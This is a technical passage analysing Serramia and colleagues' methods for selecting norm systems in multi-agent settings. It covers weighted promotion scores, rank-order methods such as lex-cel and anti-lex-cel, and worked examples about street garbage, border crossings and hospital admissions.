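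| Norm | Value | Performing (α⁺) | Skipping (α⁻) | Promotion (π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obl(cg) | Civility | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Obl(cg) | Timeliness | -0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Obl(ca) | Civility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Obl(ca) | Timeliness | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Per(kg) | Civility | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Per(kg) | Timeliness | 1 | -1 | 1 |

Replacing the narrow obligation with the wide one adds only 0.1 to civility but subtracts 0.5 from timeliness. Performing the wide action already has the highest possible civility judgement, so a more demanding norm, such as an obligation to search the streets for garbage, could not score higher on civility unless the regulator also changed its judgement of skipping.

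The judgements of skipping are also a problem, because they depend on what the agent does instead, which the model does not record. If kicking and cleaning are the only options, an agent that skips cleaning has to kick, and kicking has a civility judgement of -1, not the 0 that the table gives for skipping. Using the judgements of kicking instead, Obl(cg) would score 0.9 on civility and -0.75 on timeliness. The 0 makes more sense if the agent can also walk around the garbage. Two regulators who agree about every action could therefore still judge skipping differently if they assume different alternatives.

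### How much a permission counts

A permission scores 0 on every value when ε = 0, and the same as an obligation to perform the same action when ε = 1. Serramia and colleagues set ε to 1 in the game because they do not want to favour obligations over permissions. They say that an ε near 1 favours permissions and an ε near 0 favours obligations.

This is true only when the permission has a positive score. When the score is negative, lowering ε reduces the harm attributed to the permission. At ε = 0.5, Per(kg) would score -0.5 on civility and 0.5 on timeliness, and at ε = 0 it would score 0 on civility, as if it had no effect on that value. A regulator who lowers ε because it distrusts permissions will therefore raise the civility score of the permission to kick.

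Setting ε to 1 causes a different problem. Suppose the regulator considers a fourth norm, which permits agents to clean up garbage in their way. It would score 0.4 on civility and -0.5 on timeliness, the same as the obligation. But agents in a hurry would not use this permission, so it would affect neither value. They would use the norm that permits kicking, so an ε of 1 is about right for that norm.

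A regulator could instead set ε to the share of occasions on which it expects agents to use a permission. But that share varies from norm to norm, and the function has only one ε. Using a separate ε for each norm would violate the requirement that a score depend only on the operator and the judgements.

The effect of a permission depends on what agents may do when no norm applies. If they may do anything that no norm forbids, they can already kick garbage before the regulator enacts Per(kg). Enacting it would not change what they may do, yet it would score -1 on civility, while having no norm would score 0. The permission makes a practical difference only if it creates an exception to a wider ban, such as one on littering.

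### Good actions that nobody has to perform

If an action is good to perform but neutral to skip, an obligation to perform it can score at most 0.5 under the linear function, which is why neither cleaning norm scores higher than that on civility. Whether this limit is too low depends on what the score should measure. If agents obey Obl(ca), the street will be just as clean whether or not walking past garbage is blameworthy. How bad it is to skip an action therefore has more to do with whether it is reasonable to demand the action than with how much civility results.

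Under the linear function, obliging agents to do something good but optional always scores at least as high as permitting it. Serramia Amoros considers such obligations overrated. Giving money to charity is good, for example, but few people would want it to be compulsory. The thesis therefore proposes a second function, the supererogatory promotion function, which requires 0 < ε < 1. If an action is good or neutral to perform and bad or neutral to skip, this function multiplies the obligation's score by −α⁻(a). All other scores stay the same.

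An obligation then scores 0 if skipping the action is neutral and keeps its full score if skipping it is as blameworthy as possible. For a good action, a permission scores higher than an obligation whenever α⁻(a) is greater than −ε, meaning that skipping the action is neutral or only mildly blameworthy. In the thesis's version of the civility game, the civility judgement is 1 for taking garbage to the bin and 0 for not doing so. With ε at 0.5, a permission to take it to the bin scores 0.25 on civility and an obligation scores 0. Serramia Amoros interprets such a permission as a recommendation.

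With the judgements in the table, this function would reduce the civility score of both cleaning obligations to 0 and leave their timeliness scores negative, so the regulator would have no reason to enact either one. The choice of function can therefore rule out compulsory cleaning before anyone has ranked civility against timeliness. The regulator would recommend cleaning instead, but this would help only if agents act on recommendations, and hurried agents may not.

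The judgement that skipping cleaning is neutral is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luther and Calvin rejected the Catholic doctrine that people can do more good than duty requires, because they thought nobody does even all that duty requires. A regulator with a similarly strict view of civility might set the judgement of skipping cg to -0.8. Obl(cg) would then score 0.8 on civility under the linear function, twice its score in the table.

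The wording of the question also affects the scores. According to the encyclopedia, "good" and "bad", "right" and "wrong", and "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy" do not divide actions in the same way. Most people would call it good not to steal, but few would praise someone for it. Suppose a regulator gives stealing the worst possible judgement. A ban on theft then scores 1 if not stealing counts as fully praiseworthy, but only 0.5 if it counts as neutral. Likewise, people may blame someone who gives no thanks for a gift, but they rarely praise someone who does, so an obligation to give thanks could score at most 0.5. To make the scores comparable, the regulator has to ask the same question about every action.

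### What a norm requires and what agents do

The scores depend on what a norm requires or allows, not on whether agents comply. If every hurried agent ignores Obl(ca), the obligation to clean up all the garbage it sees, the norm still scores 0.5 on civility and -1 on timeliness, even though no agent is late.

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues write that their numerical method is not a strict application of consequentialist ethics, which weighs the consequences of actions. In 2023, however, they call their approach inherently utilitarian and list this among its limitations. Both descriptions are partly right, because the method adds up numbers as a utilitarian would but does not calculate what will happen once a norm is in force. This makes it quick to use, since the regulator can score a norm that no agent has ever followed, whereas scores based on outcomes require a simulation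 or a trial.

Directly stated support rates are more flexible here. A regulator who expects agents to ignore Obl(ca) could give it a rate of 0.1 for civility. The 2023 method does not allow this, because two norms with the same operator and the same judgements must have the same score, even if agents would obey only one of them. However, the 2023 method prevents some contradictions that direct rates allow, such as claiming that obliging agents to kick garbage and forbidding them to do so both promote civility.

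Deriving the scores from judgement functions saves work only if there are more than two candidate norms per action on average. Direct rates require one number for each norm and value, while the judgement functions require two for each action and value. The game has three norms, three actions and two values, so the regulator would need 6 direct rates or 12 judgements. If the regulator considered obliging, permitting and prohibiting each of the three actions, it would need 18 direct rates but still only 12 judgements.

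The judgements are also hard to justify as exact numbers. Serramia Amoros's thesis gives taking garbage to the bin a civility judgement of 1 and throwing it aside -0.8, while the 2023 paper gives the corresponding actions 0.8 and -1. Under the linear function, an obligation to clean up garbage in the way would score 0.5 on civility with the thesis's numbers and 0.4 with the paper's. The paper may have used a lower number to leave room for the wider cleaning action, which the thesis doesn't include. If so, the judgement of an action depends partly on which other actions the regulator is considering.

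Serramia Amoros acknowledges that expecting regulators to supply these numbers is a strong assumption, since they may know too little about the domain. Opinion surveys can provide some of the numbers, but the survey that Serramia and colleagues used in 2023 had no questions about skipping the actions they studied. So they assumed that skipping an action was exactly as bad as performing it was good, or as good as performing it was bad.

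## From value preferences to chosen norms

Each garbage norm now has one score for civility and another for timeliness. The narrow obligation to clean, Obl(cg), scores 0.4 on civility and -0.5 on timeliness. The regulator cannot tell from these scores alone whether the gain in civility outweighs the loss in timeliness, so it has to turn its preference between the two values into weights.

### From ranks to weights

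Serramia and colleagues call the weight of a value its relevance, r(v). In their 2023 paper, values of equal rank must have the same relevance, and a value of higher rank must have more relevance than one of lower rank. Many functions meet these conditions, and the paper does not treat any of them as correct for every case. Its example gives each rank a relevance of one plus the summed relevance of all lower ranks:

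r(v) = 1 + Σ r(η), where η runs over every rank below that of v.

The lowest rank has a relevance of 1, the next 1 + 1 = 2, and the next 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A value with k ranks below it therefore has a relevance of 2 to the power k, as Serramia Amoros notes. If the regulator ranks civility above timeliness, civility has a relevance of 2 and timeliness 1.

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues used the same formula in 2017 for values in a strict order, where no two values share a rank. Each value has twice the weight of the next one down, so it outweighs all the lower values combined. For example, if three values have weights 4, 2 and 1, a norm that supports only the top value scores 4, while a norm that supports both of the others scores 3.

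This is no longer true when values share a rank or when norms promote values by degrees. The formula counts each rank once, however many values it contains. If three values tie for last place below civility, each has a relevance of 1 and civility has a relevance of 2, so a norm that fully promotes those three values would score 3 and beat a norm that fully promotes civility. When norms promote values by degrees, a large effect on a low-ranked value can outweigh a small effect on a high-ranked one.

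### The value alignment score

To score a norm system Ω, Serramia and colleagues multiply the promotion π of each value by each norm by the relevance of that value, and add up the results:

va(Ω) = Σ π(v, n) · r(v), summed over every norm n in Ω and every value v.

This is the value alignment score. When civility ranks first, the three garbage norms have these scores:

- Obl(cg), cleaning up garbage in the way: 0.4 × 2 - 0.5 × 1 = 0.3
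- Obl(ca), cleaning up all garbage in sight: 0.5 × 2 - 1 × 1 = 0
- Per(kg), permission to kick: -1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = -1

The score of a system is the sum of the scores of its norms, so the regulator needs only one score for each candidate, not one for each combination. A solver then looks for the sound norm system with the highest total. It does this with a binary integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. The variables x_i and the constraints that keep the system sound work as in the program for representation and cost, but the program now maximises

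Σ x_i · va({n_i})

In the civility game, the program maximises 0.3 · x_cg + 0 · x_ca - 1 · x_kg and may choose at most one of the three norms. It chooses Obl(cg), the compromise between the two values.

A regulator could also have the program exclude weak norms, as Serramia Amoros does by barring every norm with a score of zero or less. This rule affects only norms that score exactly zero. The solver already leaves out norms with negative scores, because removing one raises the total and never makes a sound system unsound.

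### How the weights change the choice

The weights 2 and 1 come from the formula, not from evidence that civility matters twice as much as timeliness. Serramia and colleagues do not vary the weights in this example, but one can calculate the effect of different weights from their promotion scores.

Only the ratio between the weights matters, because doubling both would double every score. Let w be the relevance of civility divided by that of timeliness. If timeliness has a weight of 1, the scores are:

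- Per(kg): 1 - w
- Obl(cg): 0.4w - 0.5
- Obl(ca): 0.5w - 1
- no norm: 0

The permission to kick has a positive score only if w is less than 1. The narrow obligation has a positive score when 0.4w exceeds 0.5, so when w is greater than 1.25. The wide obligation reaches zero at w = 2, where the narrow one already scores 0.3. The wide one scores higher than the narrow one when 0.5w - 1 exceeds 0.4w - 0.5, so when w is greater than 5.

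| Weight of civility relative to timeliness (w) | Best norm system |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Per(kg): agents may kick garbage aside |
| Between 1 and 1.25 | No norm, since every candidate scores below zero |
| Between 1.25 and 5 | Obl(cg): agents must clean up what is in front of them |
| Above 5 | Obl(ca): agents must clean up everything they see |

These ratios are easier to picture as shares of a population. In a study of European survey data, Serramia and colleagues weighted religion by the share of respondents who considered it important, and permissiveness by the share who did not, instead of using the formula. In Sweden the shares were 31% and 69%, so permissiveness weighed about 2.2 times as much as religion. If a regulator weighted civility by the share of people who put it before timeliness, it would permit kicking if that share was below 50%. Between 50% and about 56% it would enact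 nothing, and between about 56% and 83% it would choose the narrow obligation. It would choose the wide obligation only above that, with a majority of more than five to one.

Small changes in the weights therefore matter only near a threshold. One regulator could weight civility at 1.3 times timeliness and another at 4.9 times, and both would enact the same norm. Yet a change from 1.2 to 1.3 is enough to introduce an obligation where there was no rule. A regulator can save effort by calculating the thresholds before trying to measure the weights exactly. Serramia and colleagues suggest something similar as future work. They propose explaining why a norm was not selected by finding the changes in promotion or preferences that would have led to its selection.

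The thresholds depend on the promotion scores, and some are much more sensitive to them than others. Replacing the narrow obligation with the wide one lowers timeliness by 0.5 and raises civility by 0.1, so the threshold is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Because the civility gain is so small, a slight change in it moves the threshold a lot. If the regulator scored cleaning up garbage that is in the way at 0.9 for civility instead of 0.8, the threshold would rise to 10. At 0.7 it would fall to about 3.3. The same changes would move the threshold of 1.25 only to about 1.11 or 1.43.

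ε, which sets how much a permission counts compared with an obligation, does not affect the choice in this game as long as it is positive. It multiplies the score of Per(kg), which becomes ε(1 - w) and still changes sign at w = 1. Below that point, both obligations score less than zero, so any positive score is enough for the permission to be chosen.

The range in which the regulator enacts nothing depends partly on how the program scores an empty system. The program gives it 0, although hurried agents will kick without permission if no other rule forbids it. A regulator could instead give the empty system the score of the behaviour it expects, which is 1 - w. The narrow obligation would then be the best choice once 0.4w - 0.5 exceeded 1 - w, at a ratio of about 1.07 instead of 1.25.

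### What a ranking leaves open

If a regulator ranks civility above timeliness, it follows only that w is greater than 1. This rules out the permission to kick, but the regulator could still choose the narrow obligation, the wide obligation or no norm at all. The formula sets w to 2, which determines the choice among these three.

With two values, the formula can produce only the ratios 2, 1 and 1/2:

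| Ranking | Weights (civility, timeliness) | Per(kg) | Obl(cg) | Obl(ca) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility first | 2, 1 | -1 | 0.3 | 0 | Obl(cg) |
| Equal | 1, 1 | 0 | -0.1 | -0.5 | Per(kg) or no norm |
| Timeliness first | 1, 2 | 1 | -0.6 | -1.5 | Per(kg) |

None of these rankings leads to the wide obligation, which requires a ratio above 5. A society that cares about civility ten times as much as timeliness gets the same norm as one that only slightly prefers civility, because a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is.

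When the two values rank equally, the permission to kick ties with having no norm. The 2023 program allows the solver to return either. The additional rule in Serramia Amoros's thesis would require the solver to return no norm, since the permission scores exactly zero.

Under the formula, values unrelated to garbage can also affect the choice. Suppose the regulator adds privacy and beauty to its list and ranks both between civility and timeliness, one above the other. Even if no garbage norm affects either of them, civility now has three ranks below it and a relevance of 8. The wide obligation then scores 3 and the narrow one 2.7, so agents have to clean up everything they see, even though the society's view of civility and timeliness has not changed.

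A regulator can prevent this by leaving out every value that no candidate norm affects. That works for a short list of norms about garbage, but not for a longer list that includes a norm about cameras, which would bring privacy back in. Stating the weights directly avoids the problem, but requires the regulator to supply numbers that a ranking was meant to make unnecessary.

### Compromises depend on the candidates

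The regulator chooses among discrete norms, so a gradual change in the weights may leave the rule unchanged. As w rises from 1.3 to 4.9, the regulator gives civility more weight but keeps the same norm. It can promote a mixture of civility and timeliness only through a norm that compromises between them, and Obl(cg) is available only because someone proposed it. Without Obl(cg), the regulator would enact no norm for ratios between 1 and 2 and the wide obligation for ratios above 2. At the published ratio of 2, these two options would tie.

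Proposing a compromise does not guarantee that any regulator will choose it. Suppose a proposed norm requires agents to clean up garbage in their way only on the journey home, and scores 0.2 on civility and -0.3 on timeliness. It has half the civility score of Obl(cg) but does more than half as much harm to timeliness. Its total, 0.2w - 0.3, is positive only when w exceeds 1.5, and Obl(cg) has a higher total for all such w. A regulator that adds up weighted scores would therefore not choose the new norm under any weights, even though some people might consider it the fairest arrangement.

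Serramia Amoros tests the three rankings on a longer list of candidates. In this version of the game, agents can take garbage to the bin, throw it aside, or throw it aside only when no other agent is nearby. The seven candidates oblige, permit or prohibit these actions, and the thesis scores them with the supererogatory promotion function, which gives little credit for making optional good deeds compulsory. The results are:

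- **Civility first:** agents may not throw garbage aside, and they have permission to take it to the bin. The score is 0.85.
- **Timeliness first:** agents must throw garbage aside whenever it is in front of them. The score is 1.2.
- **Equal ranks:** agents may throw garbage aside if nobody is nearby. The score is 0.45.

The ranking matters here, and equal ranks lead to a result between the other two. But the thesis's promotion scores also imply a fourth norm system, which permits agents to throw garbage aside in general and obliges them to do so when nobody is nearby. This system is best when w is between about 0.63 and 0.83, but no ranking of the two values can select it because the formula gives no ratio between 1/2 and 1.

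The result for civility also depends on which norms the thesis treats as incompatible. The thesis does not allow two permissions together if an agent cannot perform both actions at once. The regulator therefore cannot permit agents both to take garbage to the bin and to throw it aside safely, although an agent could have both permissions and choose which to use. If these two norms were compatible, together they would score 0.25 + 0.65 = 0.9, which is higher than the score of the published answer.

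Adding a good candidate norm can also make the weights almost irrelevant, and can then help the regulator more than settling which value matters more. For example, the regulator could add permission to throw garbage aside safely to the three norms in the 2023 paper. With the thesis's judgements of that action, the 2023 paper's linear promotion function and ε at 1, the permission scores 0.4 on civility and 0.5 on timeliness. It is as civil as the narrow obligation, and it saves time, whereas the obligation takes time. It would be the best choice for every ratio of the weights from about 0.36 to 15, which includes all three rankings.

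### Values that the regulator cannot rank

A regulator may be unable to say which of two values matters more. Serramia and colleagues' 2018 model allows for this with a partial order, in which the regulator may rank one value above another, treat the two as equal, or leave them uncompared. The regulator draws the values as points, with arrows to show preferences and plain lines to show equality. Uncompared values have no path between them.

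The program needs a number for every value, so it fills the gaps by chance. It first replaces each plain line with an arrow whose direction it decides with the equivalent of a coin flip. Each value v then has the utility

u(v) = ρ(v) + Σ u(v′), where v′ runs over the values immediately below v.

Here ρ(v) is a random number greater than 0 and at most 1, which the program draws separately for each value. The random numbers make ties between sets of values very unlikely. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that chance decides which of two unrelated values counts for more, and that some optimal solutions are more likely to come up than others.

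Chance also affects the utilities of values that the regulator has ranked. If civility ranks above timeliness, timeliness has a utility of ρ(Tim) and civility has ρ(Civ) + ρ(Tim). The ratio of civility's utility to timeliness's is 1 + ρ(Civ)/ρ(Tim), which can be any number above 1. So even when the regulator's preferences are clear, the program could recommend the narrow obligation, the wide one, or no norm at all.

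The table shows how often each result would occur if the program used the 2023 paper's promotion scores and drew each random number uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Regulator's view | Per(kg) | No norm | Obl(cg) | Obl(ca) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility above timeliness | 0% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Equal | 50% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| Not compared | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Timeliness above civility | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

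A lottery may be a fair way to decide between two equal values, but it is harder to defend when the regulator has ranked them. In one run out of eight, an agent would have to clean up every piece of garbage in sight because the program had drawn an unusual pair of numbers.

The 2018 formula also spaces the ranks differently, because it adds only the utilities of the values immediately below. For four values in a strict order, with every random number close to 1, the utilities are about 1, 2, 3 and 4, compared with 1, 2, 4 and 8 under the 2017 formula. The top value therefore outweighs the other three combined under the 2017 formula but not under the 2018 one.

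In 2023, Serramia and colleagues replaced partial orders with a full ranking, in which the regulator must either order any two values or declare them equal. They explain that partial orders would force them to make arbitrary assumptions about unrelated values. A ranking is still more flexible than the strict order of 2017, which did not allow ties. Because the method no longer uses random numbers, the same ranking always produces the same scores.

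However, the requirement forces a regulator that cannot compare civility with timeliness to rank one above the other or call them equal. Calling them equal is a definite claim, because it sets w to exactly 1. At that point, the slightest extra weight on timeliness makes the permission to kick the single best choice. Someone who finds two values hard to compare would not usually expect so small a change to settle the matter.

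Such a regulator can instead state the range of ratios it considers reasonable and use the thresholds to check which norm systems are best within that range. If it is sure that w lies between 1.5 and 4, it can enact the narrow obligation without deciding anything further. If its range runs from 0.5 to 2, it has to think harder about the values or look for a better norm system.

### A border example that does not add up

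In the 2018 border example, free crossing alone scores higher on the paper's utility formula than either of the two answers that Serramia and colleagues report, one of which adds a form for locals and the other a form for visitors. The support rates already suggested this ranking, and the formula also gives the margin.

Safety has a utility of ρ(S), and free movement, which the society prefers, has ρ(F) + ρ(S). Free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other four norms do the reverse, so the scores are:

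- Free crossing: (ρ(F) + ρ(S)) - ρ(S) = ρ(F)
- Each of the other norms: -(ρ(F) + ρ(S)) + ρ(S) = -ρ(F)
- Free crossing with a form for one group: ρ(F) - ρ(F) = 0

Since ρ(F) is always positive, free crossing alone beats both of the reported answers, which score no better than having no norms at all.

The same two answers are correct in the 2017 paper by Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, where norms cannot harm values. In that paper, free crossing scores 2 and a form scores 1, so the pair scores 3. The answers in the 2018 paper were probably carried over from the 2017 example.

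The example also shows a fault in how the 2018 program combines values with its other aims. To put value support on the same scale as representation and cost, the program divides it by the sum of all candidates' scores. In 2017 this sum was 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. With the 2018 rates it is ρ(F) - 4ρ(F) = -3ρ(F), and dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the scores.

Taken literally, the program would therefore select the norm system that serves the society's values worst. In a society that puts free movement first, that system would require everyone to register a passport and one group to also fill in a form. Dividing by the sum of the scores' absolute values, 5ρ(F), would fix this.

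The fault does not affect the paper's measurements of solving time, because those tests included no norms that harm a value. The 2023 program does not have this fault because it maximises value alignment alone. A regulator that wanted to add costs to that program would again need a common scale and would have to keep the divisor positive.

### Trading one value for another

Serramia and colleagues mention two common criticisms of utilitarian methods such as theirs. The first is that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. The second is that choosing norms only by how far the resulting actions promote or demote values may be too narrow.

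The second criticism is clearest when values are traded against each other. Because the score is a sum, enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. When timeliness ranks first in Serramia Amoros's version of the game, agents must throw garbage aside even if another agent stands where it will land. The civility score includes the risk of hitting someone, but the time saved outweighs it. A person who believes that nobody may injure others to save time would reject this norm whatever weights the values were given.

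Giving civility or safety a very large weight would make such results rarer, but a large enough gain in other values could still outweigh it. Removing unacceptable norms from the list before scoring is more reliable. The method already assumes that every candidate is acceptable, so a regulator can use this step to protect whatever it is unwilling to trade. This works only if the regulator recognises the unacceptable norms in advance, since it can't identify them from their scores.

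The sum also does not reflect who bears the loss. Under the narrow obligation, the agent that finds garbage in its way is late, and everyone else benefits from the clean street. The norm has the same score whether the garbage turns up in a different place every day or always on the same agent's route. A regulator that cares about this has to include fairness as a value and judge each action by it. Even then, the regulator is judging the action in general, not how often each agent has to perform it.

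Adding up scores lets many slightly beneficial norms outweigh a single excellent one, which is one reason Serramia Amoros also developed methods that compare norms by rank.

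## Choosing norms by rank order instead of numbers

Serramia and colleagues object to their own method of adding scores both because exact degrees of promotion are difficult to state and because several mediocre norms can together outweigh one that serves the most preferred value. By a mediocre norm they mean one that has no effect on the most preferred values but earns a small positive score from other values.

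In their border example with seven norms, free movement ranks above safety, so it has a weight of 2 and safety has a weight of 1. Free crossing promotes free movement and scores 2. Showing a passport, passing a security check and filling in a customs form each promote safety and score 1. Free crossing is incompatible with all three obligations, so the regulator must choose between it and them. Adding scores selects the three safety norms, which total 3, even though the regulator ranked free movement first.

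In 2020, Serramia and colleagues proposed choosing norms by rank order instead. The regulator ranks the values and says which values each norm promotes, but gives no degrees or weights.

### From ranked values to ranked norm systems

The 2020 paper introduces the method with three norms and two values. Norm n1 promotes value v1, while n2 and n3 promote v2. The regulator prefers v1 to v2, and n1 and n2 are exclusive. The method then takes three steps:

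1. Preference induction ranks the sets of norms that support each value, in the same order as the values. Here {n1} supports v1 and {n2, n3} supports v2, so {n1} ranks above {n2, n3}.
2. Preference grounding turns this into a ranking of single norms. n1 comes first, and n2 and n3 tie.
3. Preference lifting turns the ranking of single norms into a ranking of all norm systems. Every system with n1 ranks above every system without it. If two systems are equal in that respect, the one with more norms ranks higher.

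With ≻ for "ranks above" and ~ for "ties with", the full ranking is:

{n1, n2, n3} ≻ {n1, n2} ~ {n1, n3} ≻ {n1} ≻ {n2, n3} ≻ {n2} ~ {n3}

The regulator enacts the highest-ranked sound system. The systems {n1, n2, n3} and {n1, n2} are not sound because both contain the exclusive pair, so the regulator enacts {n1, n3}. Adding scores with weights of 2 and 1 would give the same result here, since {n1, n3} totals 3 and {n2, n3} totals 2.

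### How lex-cel ranks single norms

The grounding step uses lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence. *Ranking objects from a preference relation over their subsets* (Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti, 2019) introduced this method, which turns a ranking of sets into a ranking of their members, much as one might rank players by the teams they have played in.

Lex-cel groups sets of norms of equal rank into classes and counts how many sets in each class contain a given norm. These counts, ordered from the best class to the worst, form the norm's profile vector. Lex-cel compares two norms at the first position where their vectors differ, and the norm with the larger number there ranks higher.

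Induction ranks only the sets that support some value, so Serramia and colleagues put all other sets in a single class at the bottom. Three norms form seven non-empty sets, and each norm belongs to four of them. The profile vectors are therefore (1, 0, 3) for n1 and (0, 1, 3) for both n2 and n3. The last number never affects a comparison because every norm belongs to the same number of sets, so norms that match in the earlier positions also match in the last.

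Bernardi and colleagues proved that lex-cel is the only method that satisfies four axioms, which mean the following for norms:

- Neutrality: the names of the norms make no difference, so swapping two norms in the ranking of sets swaps them in the result.
- Coalitional anonymity: a comparison of two norms depends only on the ranks of the sets that contain one of them but not the other. The other members of those sets make no difference.
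- Monotonicity: if two norms tie and a set containing only the first of them then rises in the ranking, the first norm must come out ahead.
- Independence of the worst set: once one norm is ahead of another, reordering the sets in the bottom class cannot change that.

The last axiom lets Serramia and colleagues put all the unranked sets at the bottom without affecting the result. It also favors excellence, because high-ranking sets count before low-ranking ones. Bernardi and colleagues note that other contexts may suggest other properties, and therefore other methods, so their proof supports lex-cel only for a regulator who accepts these axioms.

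Ranking sets of norms in place of values can also lose information. Suppose a regulator ranks civility first, safety second and quiet third. One norm promotes civility and quiet, and another promotes only safety. The set containing just the first norm must rank at least as high as the set containing just the second, because civility ranks above safety, but it must also rank no higher, because quiet ranks below safety. The two norms therefore tie under the 2020 definition, although only the first promotes civility.

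The later version, in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021), does not have this fault. It counts how many values each norm promotes at each rank. The first norm then has the vector (1, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 1, 0), so the first is preferred.

### How anti-lex-cel ranks norm systems

For the lifting step, Serramia and colleagues devised anti-lex-cel, which counts how many norms a system contains from each class of equally ranked norms. It then compares the counts in dictionary order, starting with the highest-ranked class. In the three-norm example, {n1, n3} has counts (1, 1) and {n2, n3} has (0, 2), so {n1, n3} ranks higher. An older method, leximax, also compares the best members first, but it doesn't allow ties between members, and it ranks the smaller set higher when there is no other difference.

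The 2021 paper proves that anti-lex-cel is the only lifting method that satisfies another four axioms. Neutrality again means that names make no difference. Simple dominance requires that if one norm ranks above another, enacting only the first ranks above enacting only the second. Size monotonicity requires that if one system is at least as good as another, adding norms to the first makes it strictly better than the second. Independence of the worst elements requires that if one system is better than another, it stays better when the second gains norms that rank below everything in the first.

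This last axiom resolves the objection about mediocre norms, since no number of them can outweigh a better norm. Size monotonicity is more open to dispute. It fits the assumption that every candidate norm is beneficial, but a regulator who wants to impose few rules on agents would reject it.

Ranking every norm system is practical only for short lists, because n norms form 2ⁿ systems. The 2020 paper avoids this with a linear program whose variables are 0 or 1, like those of the additive method. A norm in the lowest class weighs 1, and a norm in any higher class weighs one more than all the norms in lower classes combined. In the three-norm example, the program maximises

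3x₁ + x₂ + x₃, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

The system {n1, n3} scores 4 and {n2, n3} scores 2. Serramia and colleagues proved that one system has a higher total than another exactly when it ranks higher, so the program reproduces the ordering without listing it. The regulator doesn't have to supply or defend these weights, because they follow from the ranking and the number of candidates.

Each additional class at least doubles the weight of the top class, so with more than about 50 classes the weights may become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent exactly. In that case, the regulator could solve the problem one class at a time, by finding the largest possible number of top-class norms, fixing that number, and then doing the same for the next class.

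### The border example under both methods

In the seven-norm border example, free crossing weighs 7 and each of the six safety norms weighs 1. A sound system can contain at most three safety norms, so the rank-order method chooses free crossing. Serramia and colleagues present this as an advantage over their 2018 method, which they say would choose three safety norms.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the 2018 method than it seems, because it counts only the values that norms promote, while the 2018 method also subtracts harm. With harm subtracted and the support rates of the original border example, adding scores would favour free crossing too. The comparison also sets the 2018 formula's random numbers to 1. If the program drew them uniformly between 0 and 1, the three safety norms would win in 75% of runs even without counting harm.

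The objection still applies when norms compete for another reason, such as a limited budget. Three cheap norms that each slightly promote a minor value can then displace an expensive norm that strongly promotes the most important value.

Choosing by rank order does not entirely remove the advantage of having more norms either. If free movement and safety rank equally, all seven border norms fall into one class and the largest sound system is chosen. Three safety norms are then chosen over free crossing only because there are more of them. If the regulator had written the safety requirements as a single norm, the two sides would tie.

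The method also leaves more ties than the paper reports. When safety comes first, the paper gives two best systems, each with a security check, a form for everyone, and either an identity card or a passport. But a form only for foreigners or only for locals also promotes safety, so by the paper's definitions it ranks equally with the form for everyone, and six systems tie for first place.

### Selection problems beyond norms

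In their 2021 paper, Serramia and colleagues generalise the method to what they call the dominant set selection problem. The inputs are a list of elements, the features of each element, a ranking of the features and a test of which sets are feasible. The solution is a feasible set that no other feasible set dominates, meaning that none ranks above it when one compares their best elements first. When the elements are norms, the features are values and the feasible sets are the sound norm systems. They also suggest using the method for college admissions, committees and research grants.

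They acknowledge that the method cannot express how strongly an element has a feature, or that an element works against a feature. It also cannot handle features that belong only to a whole set, such as the gender balance of a committee. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a value like fairness if it depended on how several norms together distribute burdens among agents.

### Labels for degree and harm

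*Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) adds labels for how strongly a norm promotes or demotes a value. For example, the regulator can label a norm as highly promoting a value, promoting it, neutral towards it, demoting it or highly demoting it.

For each rank of values, the method counts a norm's labels of each strength, subtracting demotions from promotions. It compares norms on the highest-ranked values first and, within a rank, on the strongest labels first. It discards every norm that does not rank above an imaginary norm that is neutral towards every value. Anti-lex-cel then ranks the systems that can be made from the remaining norms.

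The paper compares three methods on four hospital norms, with the right to life ranked above austerity. The numbers in brackets are the degrees it uses for the additive method.

| Norm | Right to life | Austerity |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | High promotion (1) | High demotion (-1) |
| Admit the young | Promotion (0.7) | Demotion (-0.2) |
| Deny everyone | High demotion (-1) | High promotion (1) |
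| Deny the elderly | High demotion (-0.8) | High promotion (0.8) |

With labels, the norm that admits everyone ranks first and the norm that admits the young ranks second. The two norms that deny admission rank below the neutral norm, so the method discards them. Admitting everyone already covers the young, so enacting both remaining norms would be redundant, and the method selects the one that admits everyone.

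The yes-or-no method selects the norms that admit the young and deny the elderly. It records that both admission norms promote the right to life and treats them as equal. It ranks the selected pair above admitting everyone because denying the elderly promotes austerity, and the method cannot record the harm to the right to life.

Adding scores leads to admitting only the young. Serramia and colleagues weight the right to life at 1 and austerity at 0.5, so admitting the young scores 0.6 and admitting everyone scores 0.5. (The utilities printed for the two denials do not match the table, but correcting them does not change the choice.) This result depends on the paper giving admitting the young a score of 0.7 on the right to life. If that score had been below 0.6, adding scores would also have chosen to admit everyone. The example shows that an uncertain number can change the choice, but not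 that adding scores generally gives worse answers.

The same paper applies rank order to ten projects from Barcelona's 2021 participatory budget, in which residents proposed and voted on public projects. If projects were funded in order of votes, an imagined budget of €2.5 million would pay for only the top two, a park and sports facilities. Serramia and colleagues assumed that residents rank green spaces first and sport last. Their method funded eight projects, including the park but not the sports facilities.

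### The garbage norms by rank order

In the public civility game, a regulator using the yes-or-no method would record that Obl(cg) and Obl(ca), the narrow and wide obligations to clean, promote civility, and that Per(kg), the permission to kick, promotes timeliness. If civility ranks first, both obligations have the profile vector (1, 0, 3) and the permission has (0, 1, 3). The program weights each obligation 2 and the permission 1. Only one of the three norms can be in force, and the two obligations tie, so the method rules out the permission to kick but does not distinguish the compromise from the fully civil norm.

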